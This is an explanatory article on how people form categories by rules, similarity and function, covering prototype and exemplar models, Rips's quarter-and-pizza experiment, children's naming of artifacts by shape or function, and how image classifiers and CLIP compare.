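# Functional and rule-based categories in human cognition, and what image classifiers can learn of them

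## Categories, similarity and image classifiers

A category is a set of things that people treat as the same for some purpose, such as naming them, drawing inferences about them or deciding what to do with them. The category "dog" consists of the animals themselves, while the concept of a dog is a person's idea of them. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1950s on how people decide what belongs in a category, and much of that work concerns resemblance. People also sort things by function, by rules, and by beliefs about their underlying nature. Engineers in computer vision face a related problem when they build image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return the name of a category. Both fields are concerned with how much of human categorization such programs can learn from pictures.

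Whether a beanbag that someone uses as a seat counts as a chair depends on the criterion. Judged by looks, it probably isn't one, because it has no legs or back and resembles a large cushion. Judged by use, it is a chair because somebody is sitting on it, but so is a tree stump that someone sits on. Judged by definition, it is a chair if a chair is "a seat for one person", but not if a chair is "a seat with legs and a back". If the maker's intention decides, the answer depends on the object's history, specifically whether the manufacturer sewed the sack for sitting on or for shipping the beads inside it.

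Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, discussed the word "chair" in *The Function of Structures*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He noted that many chairs do not divide into legs, back and seat, and that chairs have little in common except their intended use. But defining a chair as "something you can sit upon" seemed to him to make it as insubstantial as a wish. He proposed combining the descriptions of structure and use by recording which part of the chair serves which need of the body. Someone who knows this can work out when a box will do as a seat. In the chapter *Object Recognition* of their textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024), Torralba, Isola and Freeman add that people can probably see whether a surface can be sat on, but may not be able to see that some such surfaces are, by convention, meant to hold other objects.

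### What categories are for

No two chairs are alike, and the word "chair" is useful because it leaves out most of the differences. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, cite estimates that people can tell apart at least 10,000 colours, far more than they have colour concepts for. Grouping things this way saves a lot of memory and speech. Categories also support inference. Someone who hears that there is a dog behind the door can expect four legs, panting and barking. Categories guide action too, as when a driver identifies a sign as a stop sign and brakes.

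Goldstone and colleagues give peaches, llamas, telephone answering machines and Ringo Starr as an example of a category nobody needs, because membership in it predicts almost nothing. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators compared categories by asking people to list the features of things at several levels of generality. Members of a middle-level category such as "chair" shared far more features than members of "furniture", and almost as many as members of "kitchen chair". Rosch called this the basic level. Many of the labels on which engineers train image classifiers are at this level.

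### Definitions and typicality

Before Rosch's work, most psychologists assumed that a category has a definition, a set of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does. Douglas Medin and Edward Smith later named this the classical view. Jerome Bruner and his colleagues published the best-known experiments in keeping with this view in 1956. Their subjects picked cards that varied in shape, colour, number and border, learned after each pick whether the card fitted a hidden rule, and tried to work out the rule.

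Outside the laboratory, definitions of categories proved hard to find. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game", which has no definition that includes Frisbee, professional baseball and roulette but excludes wars, debates and leisurely walks. He proposed that members of such a category share a family resemblance, with many overlapping features but none common to all. Even "bachelor" is hard to define, since "unmarried man" includes the Pope. Different private definitions could explain why people disagree about whether a starfish is a fish, but not why the same people gave different answers to the same questions on different occasions, as McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1978.

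The objection to the classical view that did most to change the field came from typicality, the degree to which a member seems a good example of its category. People reliably rate some birds as better examples than others, although the classical view treats a robin and an eagle alike because both meet the conditions for being a bird. Rosch and Mervis showed in 1975 that they could predict such ratings fairly well by counting how many of an item's listed properties other members of the category shared. People also confirm faster that typical items belong to a category, mention them earlier when asked for examples, and more readily extend facts about them to the rest of the category. Psychologists still kept a place for rules in their accounts of categories, because people sometimes let a rule override resemblance.

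### Prototypes and remembered examples

According to prototype theory, which Rosch's findings suggested, a person stores a summary of each category, the prototype, and assigns a new thing to the category whose prototype it most resembles. The summary can be the most common value of each feature or the average. If four lizards have tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, the most common length is 3 inches and the average is 4. The classic evidence for this theory is Posner and Keele's 1968 experiment. They made patterns of nine dots, shifted the dots at random to produce distorted versions, and taught people to sort these. Afterwards, people sorted the original patterns, which they had never seen, better than new distortions.

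Exemplar theory dispenses with the summary. A person remembers individual examples and compares a new thing with all of them. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model is the standard version, and Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set out its arithmetic in a simple form. The distance d between two things is the sum of their differences on each feature, with a weight on each feature for the attention it receives. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

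s = exp(−c·d)

Here c is a number for sensitivity, which sets how steeply similarity drops as things grow apart. Identical things have a similarity of 1. The probability that a person puts the new thing in category A is

P(A) = (summed similarity to A's examples) ÷ (summed similarity to all examples, in A and in the rival categories).

Suppose a person has to call the beanbag a chair or a cushion, and one made-up feature places every object on a line, with the beanbag at 0. The person remembers two chairs, at 1 and 5, and two cushions, both at −3. With c = 1, the beanbag's similarities to the chairs are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−5) = 0.007, for a total of 0.375. Its similarity to each cushion is exp(−3) = 0.050, for a total of 0.100. The probability of "chair" is therefore 0.375 ÷ 0.475, or about 79%. The exemplar rule favours "chair" because one remembered chair is close to the beanbag. A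 prototype rule gives a tie, because the average chair, at 3, and the average cushion, at −3, are equally far from the beanbag. With c = 0.1, the exemplar rule's probability of "chair" falls to just above 50%.

Remembered examples can also capture categories that have no useful average. *Similarity-Dissimilarity Competition in Disjunctive Classification Tasks* gives a case like "red or square, but not both". The two categories have the same average, so prototypes based on those averages cannot distinguish them, but summing an item's similarity to remembered examples still gives it a 61% chance of being classified correctly. Typicality is consistent with both theories, since a robin can be typical because it is near the prototype or because its summed similarity to remembered birds is high.

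Experimenters have therefore looked for cases in which the theories disagree, usually exceptions. In one common design, people learn two categories of nonsense words. Most words in the first category differ by a letter from "gafuzi" and most in the second by a letter from "livamo", but the first category also includes "livazo". A prototype rule must get "livazo" wrong. People get such words wrong early on and right later, which *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes as a shift from prototype-like to exemplar-like behaviour. Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that any shift takes place, because an exemplar model also misclassifies exceptions when its sensitivity is low. They found that exemplar memories that fade with time, without any prototype, also reproduce a pattern in which accuracy falls as words come up less often. A model with both exemplars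 and prototypes fitted the data equally well, so they prefer exemplars alone for simplicity and fit with earlier findings.

There are also intermediate models, such as SUSTAIN, which stores a few clusters per category (*Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, 2025). Goldstone and colleagues observe that researchers tend to find evidence for whichever theory their artificial categories suit. They conclude that people have several strategies and switch between them, which seems the most sensible reading of a dispute that has lasted almost fifty years.

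### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high, the size used in the CIFAR-10 collection, has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that turns these numbers into one score for each label on a fixed list.

A simple linear image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each label. The weights for one label amount to a template, which *Linear Classification* (2017), from the notes to Stanford's computer vision course, also calls a "prototype". A "ship" template, for instance, may put positive weights on blue, because photographs of ships contain a lot of water. A slide from a lecture by Johnson (2022) shows the weakness of using a single template for all horses, which is that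 the template comes out with two heads. Matching one picture of a chair against the raw pixels of a scene does no better, and slides from the University of North Carolina describe the output as "pretty much garbage".

Before scoring an image, a modern classifier turns the pixels into features with a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a convolutional network, small filters slide across the picture and respond to patterns, and later layers combine the responses of earlier ones. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image and can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. MIT's *Representation Learning* gives the example of two photographs of golden retrievers, whose embeddings should be close together even if their pixels differ a great deal. The last layer works like the simple classifier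 but takes the embedding as its input. It computes a score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Both the features and the final weights come from training. People label a large set of images. For each image, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole set many times. The procedure includes no definition of a chair, and it reinforces any feature that helps to reproduce the labels.

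The last layer of an image classifier works much like a prototype model. Suppose a prototype model measures the squared straight-line distance between an embedding x and a prototype p, which equals |x|² − 2x·p + |p|². The term |x|² is the same for every category, so it cancels when the model divides each category's similarity by the total. What remains is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant for each category, which is what a classifier's last layer calculates. The counterpart of exemplar theory is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the labelled images whose embeddings lie closest to the new one and takes a majority vote of their labels.

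For *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. They then applied prototype and exemplar rules to several numerical descriptions of the same photographs and compared the predictions with people's choices. The choice of description affected the accuracy of the predictions much more than the choice of rule. Embeddings from networks trained on labels predicted people's choices well, while raw pixels and hand-designed features did badly, and prototype rules did about as well as exemplar rules. For photographs on which people disagreed, the psychological rules improved on the network's own probabilities. Some of the prototype rules' success was to be expected, because training shapes these embeddings so that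 simple boundaries separate the labels. Participants also saw only a picture and chose from ten familiar names, so the results concern recognition by sight and leave open whether the embeddings contain any information about what objects are used for.

### Images tied to words

A classifier with a fixed list of labels that lacks "beanbag" has to call a beanbag something else. CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, has no fixed list. One of its two networks turns images into embeddings, and the other does the same for text. The researchers trained both on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that an image and its own text land close together and mismatched pairs land far apart. Yeung-Levy and Wang point to earlier work, from 2020, that learned from text in this way on medical images. To classify a picture, a user writes the candidate categories in words,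 and the program picks the text whose embedding is nearest to the image's. As Ontario Tech University's *CLIP* explains, this needs no labelled examples of those categories. The embedded phrase "a photo of a chair" works like a prototype, but it comes from language.

A vision-language model, in the sense used here, connects an image network to a language model, a program that generates text, so that a user can show it a picture and ask a question. CLIP can only select the best fit from a set of supplied phrases, but a vision-language model can generate the answer that the object is a beanbag and that people sit on it. The information that people sit on beanbags may come more from the language model's training text than from the picture.

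Writers on these systems use "purely visual" in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the model takes only an image as input, that it learned only from images and their category labels, or that the features it learned capture only appearance, such as shape, colour and texture. A CIFAR-10 classifier is purely visual in its input and its training. CLIP's image network also takes only an image, but it was trained with captions.

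Neither fact settles what the features capture. If the people who label photographs put beanbags under "chair" because people sit on them, the labels reflect use, and training pushes the network to group beanbags with dining chairs. The network might learn features related to sitting, or it might equally add "lumpy sack" to the appearances it associates with the label. The following sections keep the three meanings separate and use "purely visual classifier" for a model that receives only an image and learned from labelled images, whatever its features capture.

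## Rules and similarity

A rule-based category has a stated condition for membership, and anything that meets the condition belongs, however unusual it looks. An even number is one that divides by two without remainder, so 798 is as even as 4. A sharp boundary is not enough to make a category rule-based. Suppose a bar may serve only people over 21. One doorman reads the date of birth on each customer's identity card. Another ignores cards and lets in everyone who looks old enough, judging by height, skin, clothes and voice. If the second doorman is consistent, there is a sharp line between the people he admits and the people he turns away, but he draws it by resemblance, so a beard can make up for a boyish voice. The first doorman turns away anyone born even a week too late, whatever they look like.

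An experimenter can find out which kind of category someone is using by changing a feature that the rule does not mention. Someone applying the rule will give the same answer, but someone judging by similarity may change theirs, because any feature that counts towards resemblance can affect the judgment. Several weak features together can even outweigh a strong one.

Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, give the triangle as an example of a concept with a definition, "a closed geometric form having three sides". They add that it is unclear whether the concept also includes facts such as that geometry books discuss triangles. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s studied which rules people learn most easily, comparing rules such as "red and striped" and "red or striped". After Rosch's findings on typicality, the burden of proof shifted to defenders of rules, who had to show that people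 use anything besides similarity.

### The quarter and the pizza

Rips (1989) made the best-known attempt to show this in *Similarity, typicality, and categorization*. He began with the view he opposed, that an object belongs to a category if it is similar enough to the members a person already knows. On this view, someone who sees a white object with an elliptical profile compares it with eggs, turnips and Christmas ornaments and picks the best match. Rips then looked for cases in which people choose a category other than the best match.

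In one experiment he used pairs of categories, one with a fixed size and one with a variable size. For example, the law fixes the size of a US quarter at just under an inch across, while pizzas come in many sizes. According to Stewart and Chater's *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, participants estimated the largest size for the smaller category and the smallest size for the larger one. They then heard about an object halfway between the two estimates and learned how the experimenter had chosen that size. In this example, the only other thing they knew about the object was that it was round. One group said which category the object was more likely to belong to, and a different group said which category it was more similar to.

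Later papers give different sizes for the object, probably because the value depended on people's estimates. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) gives 3 inches, halfway between a 1-inch quarter and a 5-inch pizza, while *The Relation of Similarity to Naming* (Sloman, Malt and Shi, 1997) gives 3.5 inches. Thibaut and Dupont also report that 63% of Rips's categorization group chose the variable category, such as pizza, while 69% of his similarity group found the object more similar to the fixed one, such as the quarter. These are clear majorities, but more than a third of the categorization group chose the fixed category. Rips asked the two questions of different people, so the result does not show that any one person would have given both answers.

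The argument from this result to the conclusion that categorization is not similarity has four steps.

1. If people categorize by similarity, they put an object in the category that it resembles more.
2. So if most people find an object more similar to quarters than to pizzas, most people should also think it more likely to be a quarter.
3. Most people found the object more similar to quarters and thought it more likely to be a pizza.
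4. So people did not categorize this object by similarity.

Rips argued that people know quarters cannot be 3 inches across, and that this knowledge overrides the resemblance. He made the same argument using stories about animals that change their appearance and artifacts whose makers intended them for another use.

The second step tacitly assumes that the similarity people report when asked is the same similarity that would guide their categorizing, and that both groups had the same features in mind. Most replies to Rips deny one of these assumptions. The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, since judgments about an odd object that nobody has seen before cannot show that people ignore similarity when they recognise a dog.

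### Replications and a silver disc

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994. Some participants heard only the size of the object, as in Rips's version. Others also heard about a feature typical of the fixed category, such as that the round object was "silver colored". The figures below are those given by Thibaut and Dupont, restated as choices of the variable category.

| Study | Description of the object | Said it was more likely to be in the variable category | Found it more similar to the variable category |
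|---|---|---|---|
| Rips, 1989 | size only | 63% | 31% |
| Smith and Sloman, 1994 | size only | 67% | 50% |
| Smith and Sloman, 1994 | size and a typical feature of the fixed category | 23% | 26% |

With the bare description, the gap between the two questions shrank from 32 points to 17, and people no longer found the object more similar to the quarter. With the silver colour added, the gap vanished, and most people called the object a quarter although it was still far too big. If they had been applying a rule about diameter, the colour should have made no difference. Sloman and colleagues say the gap also depended on asking people to think aloud, presumably because people who must justify an answer look for a reason they can put into words. They also object to Rips's question, because "is it more likely to be an X or a Y?" mixes the choice of a name with beliefs about what kind of thing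 the object is.

Thibaut and Dupont thought that neither experiment had properly separated a defining feature from a typical one, so they designed shapes that did. Each shape had four legs, grouped as one and three in category A and two and two in category B. Six of the ten shapes in each category also had a conspicuous top, mushroom-shaped in A and angular in B. Twenty-two students at the University of Liège learned the categories until they had classified the whole set twice without a mistake. They then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. For each one, they said which category it belonged to and which category it was more similar to.

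Ten of the eleven students in the main condition put nearly all of these shapes in one category but judged them more similar to the other. They categorized by the legs and judged similarity by the tops. This is better evidence than Rips's, because the same person gave both answers. In a second condition, one shape in each category had the "wrong" top during training. Students still categorized by the legs, but only two of the eleven showed this mismatch, because their similarity judgments now followed the legs too. Thibaut and Dupont concluded that categorizing and judging similarity are a single process that sometimes uses different features.

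### Similar in what respect?

This reading depends on a point that philosophers made before psychologists did. Nelson Goodman, who called similarity "invidious, insidious, a pretender, an impostor, a quack", complained that "A is similar to B" is empty until someone adds in what respect. *Respects for Similarity*, by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, gives the example that calling John similar to Bill is hardly informative until the speaker explains that both are keen chess players. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so a theory has to specify which properties count, and that choice then provides most of the explanation. Experiments show that people's similarity judgments are flexible. People judge a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the context is pets than when they have no context. Told that a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old explains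 that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult explains that both hold water and give it back later.

Medin and colleagues think that similarity can survive the criticism, because comparing two particular things limits the respects that matter, in ways that researchers can study. But the criticism weakens both sides' arguments about the pizza. The disc is closer to a quarter in inches, but closer to a pizza in being a size that the category allows. If defenders of similarity may decide after seeing the results that people categorized by allowed size and judged similarity in inches, Rips's argument fails at its second step, but their theory can then accommodate any result. Hampton makes the same point about triangles in *Similarity and Categorization*. Saying that all triangles are similar in having three sides only repeats that they all meet the definition.

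Hahn and Chater (1998) observe that evidence on whether people categorize by rules or by similarity is hard to interpret because theories of both take so many forms. The contrast is clearest at the extremes, where a rule requires a strict match on a few features and ignores the rest, while similarity depends on the degree of match across many features, so a close match on some can make up for a poor match on others.

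Most everyday categories seem to depend more on similarity than on rules. Hampton reanalysed older data in which one group had rated how typical various items were of common categories and another had said whether each item belonged. For sports, people almost always said yes above a certain level of typicality and no below it, but many fish items departed from this pattern. Judgements also conflict in ways that no set of fixed rules would allow. In one of Hampton's studies, 80% of one group said that tree houses were buildings, while everyone in another group said that they were dwellings that are not buildings. He argues that people judge similarity afresh each time because each question brings different features to mind.

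### What a classifier can get from spread

Defenders of exemplar theory have a more exact reply, which is that sensitivity can differ between categories. In the exemplar model, similarity falls off with distance d as exp(−c·d), where the sensitivity c is usually the same for every category. Suppose a person remembers one 1-inch quarter and one 12-inch pizza and has to classify a 3-inch disc. With c = 0.3 for both, the disc's similarity to the quarter is exp(−0.6) = 0.549 and its similarity to the pizza is exp(−2.7) = 0.067. The probability of "pizza" is 0.067 ÷ 0.616, or about 11%. If quarters instead have c = 3 and pizzas keep c = 0.3, the disc's similarity to the quarter drops to exp(−6) = 0.002 and the probability of "pizza" rises to 96%.

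Using two sensitivities makes sense because a person who wants to be right as often as possible should require a nearly exact match for things that hardly vary and accept a looser match for things that vary more. Koen Lamberts found evidence that people do this. He told participants that a new face was either the brother or the cousin of a face they had studied, and across three experiments they required a closer match for brothers.

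On this account, the similarity that people report also differs from the similarity that the model adds up. In 1993 Rips and Allan Collins showed people a chart of 100 daily high temperatures from February and August, with one hump for each month. People judged temperatures near a hump most likely to be in the set, but gave the highest similarity ratings to temperatures in the middle of the chart. Rips and Collins took this as more evidence against similarity. Yet an exemplar model that sums similarity to all 100 days also gives its highest totals near the humps, and no setting of the model gives the highest totals in the middle. The model therefore predicts the likelihood judgments correctly, and the similarity ratings must measure something else. The reply works, although the second sensitivity now represents the fact that quarters barely vary, which Rips had attributed to a rule.

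A statistical classifier can acquire that knowledge from examples. Quarters average 0.955 inch across. Suppose that their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 0.01 inch, which is generous for a coin, and that pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3. For a bell-shaped distribution with average m and standard deviation s, the probability density at size x is

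f(x) = exp(−(x − m)² ÷ 2s²) ÷ (s√(2π)).

The 3-inch disc is 2.045 inches from the average quarter and 9 inches from the average pizza, so distance alone would make it a quarter. But it lies about 204 standard deviations from the average quarter and only 3 from the average pizza. The probability density at 3 inches is 0.0015 for pizzas and less than 10^-9,000 for quarters, so the disc is classed as a pizza, and no realistic difference in how common coins and pizzas are could reverse that. The standard deviation of quarters would have to reach nearly 0.6 inch before the two densities were equal.

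So a program that learns the average and spread of each category gives the same answer as the rule without using a rule. But it gives that answer only when it has to choose between the two categories. On these figures, fewer than one pizza in 700 would be as small as 3 inches, and a real 3-inch disc is more likely to be a coaster or a jar lid. Hampton notes that Rips's question also assumed the object had to be one or the other. Not every classifier learns spread. If a program only has to separate labelled quarters from labelled pizzas of 5 inches and up, any cut-off between 1 and 5 inches works without error, so the labels don't determine how it classifies a 3-inch disc.

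People do not always use spread either. Stewart and Chater showed 64 students circles with a dot on the rim, where the position of the dot determined the category. The dots of one category varied more than those of the other, with standard deviations of 28 and 11 degrees. The students then classified a dot exactly halfway between the nearest members of the two categories. Those who had seen the examples one at a time put it in the more variable category only 25% of the time. Those who had seen all the examples side by side did so 51% of the time without a hint that one category varied more, and 74% with one. The first group behaved like an exemplar model with a single sensitivity, and the last group like the statistical classifier. People more often learn one example at a time, so these results suggest that they often need the spread pointed out before they use it.

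### One learning system or two

In Stewart and Chater's experiment, what people noticed and could say affected how they categorized. Gregory Ashby, Todd Maddox and their colleagues have made a larger claim, that people learn rules with one mental system and other categories with another. They compare two kinds of task, both using simple pictures that vary in two ways, such as lines that differ in length and slant. In a rule-based task, people can state the rule in a short sentence, such as "long lines are in category A" or "lines that are both long and steep are in category A". In an information-integration task, the boundary between the categories is diagonal on a plot of length against slant, so a line's category depends on the balance between the two. People can learn these categories but struggle to describe them, because length and slant have no common unit.

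Categories that line up with a single feature are also easier to learn when people perceive the features separately, as they do size and colour. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues set out to explain this effect in *REFRESH*.

In Ashby's 1998 theory, COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), the verbal system tries out rules and holds them in working memory, the mind's short-term store. The implicit system gradually associates kinds of picture with responses. The theory predicts that a second task that occupies working memory should interfere with rule learning but not with information-integration learning. Waldron and Ashby reported this pattern in 2001. People doing a second task needed 350% more trials to learn a simple rule, but the task had no significant effect on their learning of a complex information-integration category. In 2003, Maddox, Ashby and Corey Bohil found the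 opposite pattern when they delayed feedback by a few seconds, which harmed information-integration learning but not rule learning.

Critics accept many of these results but deny that they require two systems. Nosofsky and John Kruschke answered the 2001 study with an exemplar model in which the second task slows people in learning which feature to attend to. Learning a simple rule suffers most because it depends on attending to one feature and ignoring the others. In earlier work, five people learned categories with a sloping boundary, and all five behaved as if the boundary were flatter, closer to a one-feature rule. Ashby's group attributed this to the verbal system, but an exemplar model predicts the same result if people attend more to the more useful feature.

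Another experiment and a later repeat of it suggest that people follow a rule more strictly when they can read feature values as numbers than when they have to judge them by eye. Michael Erickson and Kruschke taught people a one-feature rule with an exception on each side of the boundary, using rectangles that contained a vertical line. They then tested new rectangles that were all equally far from the boundary, some of them close to an exception. People assigned the rectangles near an exception to the exception's category 11% of the time and the others 10% of the time, as expected if they were applying the rule. But the display had also shown the value of each feature as a number. When other researchers repeated the experiment without the numbers, the figures were 34% and 4%, which suggests that people were then relying on resemblance to the exception.

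Researchers still disagree about whether people use two systems to learn categories from examples, but both sides accept that people can follow a rule they are told.

### How strictly people follow a rule

People apply even simple definitions imperfectly. Gary Lupyan reported in 2013 that educated adults often deny that scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, are triangles, and that some class 798 as an odd number. Two of the digits in 798 are odd, so it resembles an odd number in a way that is irrelevant to whether it is even. Many of the participants could state the correct definition, and the mistakes persisted without a time limit. A sizeable minority thought that 400 was more even than 798 and that an equilateral triangle was a better triangle than any other. In other experiments, people who were given an explicit rule for a new category were still influenced by similarity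 to earlier examples.

Lupyan concluded that people only approximate rules and never fully escape the details of the case in front of them. The data also allow the weaker conclusion that people do not represent a triangle by its definition alone, since they find some triangles more typical than others, but that the definition still plays a part. Someone who misjudges a thin, slanting triangle can count its sides and recognize the mistake, whereas someone unsure whether a tree house is a building has no comparable check.

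Counting sides works equally well for triangles unlike any the person has seen, such as one a mile long or one made of three parked buses. A boundary learned from examples also classifies such cases, but the result depends on how the boundary happens to run where there were no examples, as with the cut-off between quarters and pizzas.

People can also change a rule after reading one sentence. In 2010 the United States Mint began to issue silver coins 3 inches across with a face value of a quarter dollar. Anyone who reads this can immediately revise their answer to Rips's question, and will still call a 3-inch disc of dough and cheese a pizza. A classifier that had learned the size of quarters only from labelled examples would need new examples and more training to make the same change.

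## Function against form in naming artifacts

Rule-based categories ought to be easiest to find among artifacts, the things people make, because most artifacts have a purpose. A waiter's folding corkscrew and a lever model with two arms look little alike, but both pull corks and both are called corkscrews. If pulling corks is the rule for the word, anyone who knows what an object does also knows whether to call it a corkscrew. Ordinary naming can't show whether people follow such rules, because an object's looks and use nearly always suggest the same name. As Gentner noted in *A Study of Early Word Meaning Using Artificial Objects* (1978), most things built to float resemble boats. Psychologists have therefore built or described objects whose looks suggest one name and whose use suggests another.

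Current function is what people use an object for now. Form is what an observer can perceive of the object, chiefly its shape but also its colour and material. Both can fail to match intended function, the use the maker had in mind, which some theorists think decides what kind of artifact a thing is. Hampton, Storms and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, give the example of a tower in the port of Collioure, in south-west France. It began in the Middle Ages as a lighthouse, became the bell tower of a chapel in the 18th century, and acquired a Tuscan-style cupola in the 19th. It is not obvious whether the tower is still a lighthouse.

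### Jiggies and zimbos

In the standard experiment, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name such as "dax", and demonstrates what it does. The child then sees two more objects, one with the same shape but a different function and one with the same function but a different shape. The adult asks which is also a dax, and the child's choice shows whether they attached the name to the shape or the function.

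Gentner ran an early experiment on form and function to settle a dispute about children's first words. Eve Clark had proposed that the meanings of these words are based on perceptual features, and Katherine Nelson that they are based on what objects do. Gentner built a "jiggy", a blue and yellow box with an orange face whose eyes and nose moved when a child worked a lever. She also built a "zimbo", a converted gumball machine that gave out jellybeans when a child worked a similar lever. Children met both during a laboratory visit and learned their names as they would those of any toys. Gentner then showed them a third machine that looked almost exactly like the jiggy but gave out jellybeans, and asked what it was.

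Children between two and a half and five mostly called the hybrid a jiggy, going by form, even though they loved the jellybeans, repeatedly asked for the zimbo, and had learned its name faster. Gentner concluded that function affects which names children learn first, while form supplies most of what the names mean to them. Children in the middle of the study's age range mostly named the hybrid by function, but older participants mostly named it by form again. Her explanation was that children who have just begun to understand mechanisms rely on them too much for a while, much as they say "digged" after learning the past tense.

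That last pattern needs more evidence than she had. Her 57 participants, from toddlers to adults, fell into four age groups, with about seven people of each sex in each group. Adults also often answered "jiggy-zimbo" until she made them choose. They might reasonably have thought that somebody had fitted a jiggy with a jellybean dispenser.

Later experiments confirmed that young children prefer to extend names by shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. In 1998 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones compared preschool children with adults on invented and familiar objects. The children extended names by shape even when they had information about function, while the adults went by function more often. Smith, Jones and Landau had earlier explained the bias as a product of attention that requires no thought about what objects are for. On this account, many of a child's first nouns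 name solid things with a characteristic shape, so the phrase "this is a dax" comes to direct the child's attention to shape automatically. The preference also changes with context, which is evidence for such a mechanism. Children attend to shape when an adult gives a countable name to a rigid object, but to texture or colour when the object has eyes or is not rigid.

### When children follow function

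Other researchers disputed the claim that function becomes central only at about six. Truxaw and colleagues (2006) list several who maintained that much younger children are sensitive to function. The most detailed studies come from Deborah Kemler Nelson's laboratory. In *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions*, Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues (2000) designed objects whose functions followed simply from parts that a child could see. Two-year-olds extended the objects' names by function after only a brief acquaintance with them, even when nobody demonstrated the function and the children had to discover it themselves.

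Kemler Nelson, Frankenfield and colleagues (2000), in *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts*, tested whether the fit between an object's parts and its purpose affects how children name it. Four-year-olds extended a name by function more often when the function plausibly explained the object's structure. They also did so more often when they answered slowly. In a third experiment, they considered function more when extending names than when judging which objects were similar.

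These results count against the idea that children name objects purely by a reflex towards shape, since a reflex should not depend on whether the function makes sense. But they don't refute the shape bias in children who answer quickly, or who see a function that could belong to an object of any shape. Children may use both shape and function, and the slow answers suggest that using function takes more work. In *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object* (2006), adults and young children decided which new objects shared a name. Even the young children extended the name to objects that could still do the job and not to objects that couldn't, though they relied more on overall resemblance than the adults did.

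Whether people sort artifacts by form or function can also depend on how noticeable an experimenter makes each difference. *The Role of Dimensional Distinctiveness in Children's and Adults' Artifact Categorization* (2005) describes an experiment in which some participants first sorted computer-animated artifacts that differed more noticeably in looks than in function, and others sorted artifacts that differed more noticeably in function. Both groups then sorted a set in which the two differences were equally noticeable. Adults sorted by function every time, while preschool children's sorting depended on which difference stood out. If young children have no firm belief about how to sort unfamiliar artifacts, an experimenter can get either result by choosing the objects, and both sides in the dispute may have done so unintentionally.

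### Teaching infants to name by function

Infants may prefer shape because function is too hard for them to understand, since it involves an agent, an action, an object and often a second object that the action affects. Or function may be harder to perceive, since it appears only when somebody uses the object, while shape is visible at once. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *Beyond the Shape of Things* that training should not help if function is too hard to understand. They gave 24 infants aged 17 months a weekly 12-minute play session for seven weeks, and used the sessions to teach half of them names that went with functions.

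In the training group, the experimenter taught four invented words, each with two objects that did the same job but differed in shape and colour. Both "kivs", for example, could cut Play-Doh. The experimenter also brought out an object that matched one kiv in shape and the other in colour, tried and failed to cut Play-Doh with it, and explained that it was not a kiv because it could not do this. The control group played with the same objects for the same time without hearing their names or seeing what they were for.

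At about 19 months, all the infants saw new objects with new names. Each time, the experimenter named one object, showed what it did, silently demonstrated whether three others could do the same, and asked for another one with that name. One of the three matched the named object in function, one in shape and one in colour, so guessing would pick the function match 33% of the time. The trained infants chose by function 57.7% of the time and the control infants 40.0%, which was not reliably above chance. The trained infants had therefore learned something more general than the meanings of four words.

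Each group had only 12 infants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The control infants also heard no names for the objects during the seven weeks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about function from the effect of practice at this kind of naming game. Even so, infants probably could not have passed the test with new objects without some grasp of function. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude that shape comes first because it is easier to perceive. The training did not make the infants' vocabularies grow faster outside the laboratory, although similar training on shape had done so in an earlier study. For things such as spoons, either shape or function is usually enough to get the name right.

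### Uses that move the boundary

Evidence that function affects how adults name artifacts goes back to experiments that the linguist William Labov published in 1973, in which people named drawings of cup-like vessels. The vessels ranged from about as wide as they were deep to two and a half times as wide. As width increased, gradually fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl". Labov then asked people to imagine the same vessels in use, for instance holding coffee, mashed potatoes or cut flowers. At some widths, most people called a vessel a "cup" when they imagined no contents but a "bowl" when they imagined it holding mashed potatoes.

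Labov's participants seem to have combined function and shape, so that evidence of one kind could make up for a lack of the other, as happens in similarity-based categorization. A rule based on only one of them would not produce this pattern, because people following it would ignore either the vessel's width or the coffee in it.

Function can also determine which parts of a shape matter. In 1997 Emilie Lin and Gregory Murphy showed people drawings of an invented tool with a loop at one end. They told one group that hunters slipped the loop over an animal's head and pulled it tight. They told another that the tool spread liquid fertilizer and that the loop was only for hanging it up. Both groups then judged the same new drawings, some of which lacked a part. A tool without a loop was a poor example for people who thought it caught animals, but an acceptable one for people who thought it spread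 fertilizer, so the difference came from their beliefs about the tool's use. It persisted when the drawings appeared only briefly, which suggests that the belief had become part of how people saw the tool and required no separate reasoning.

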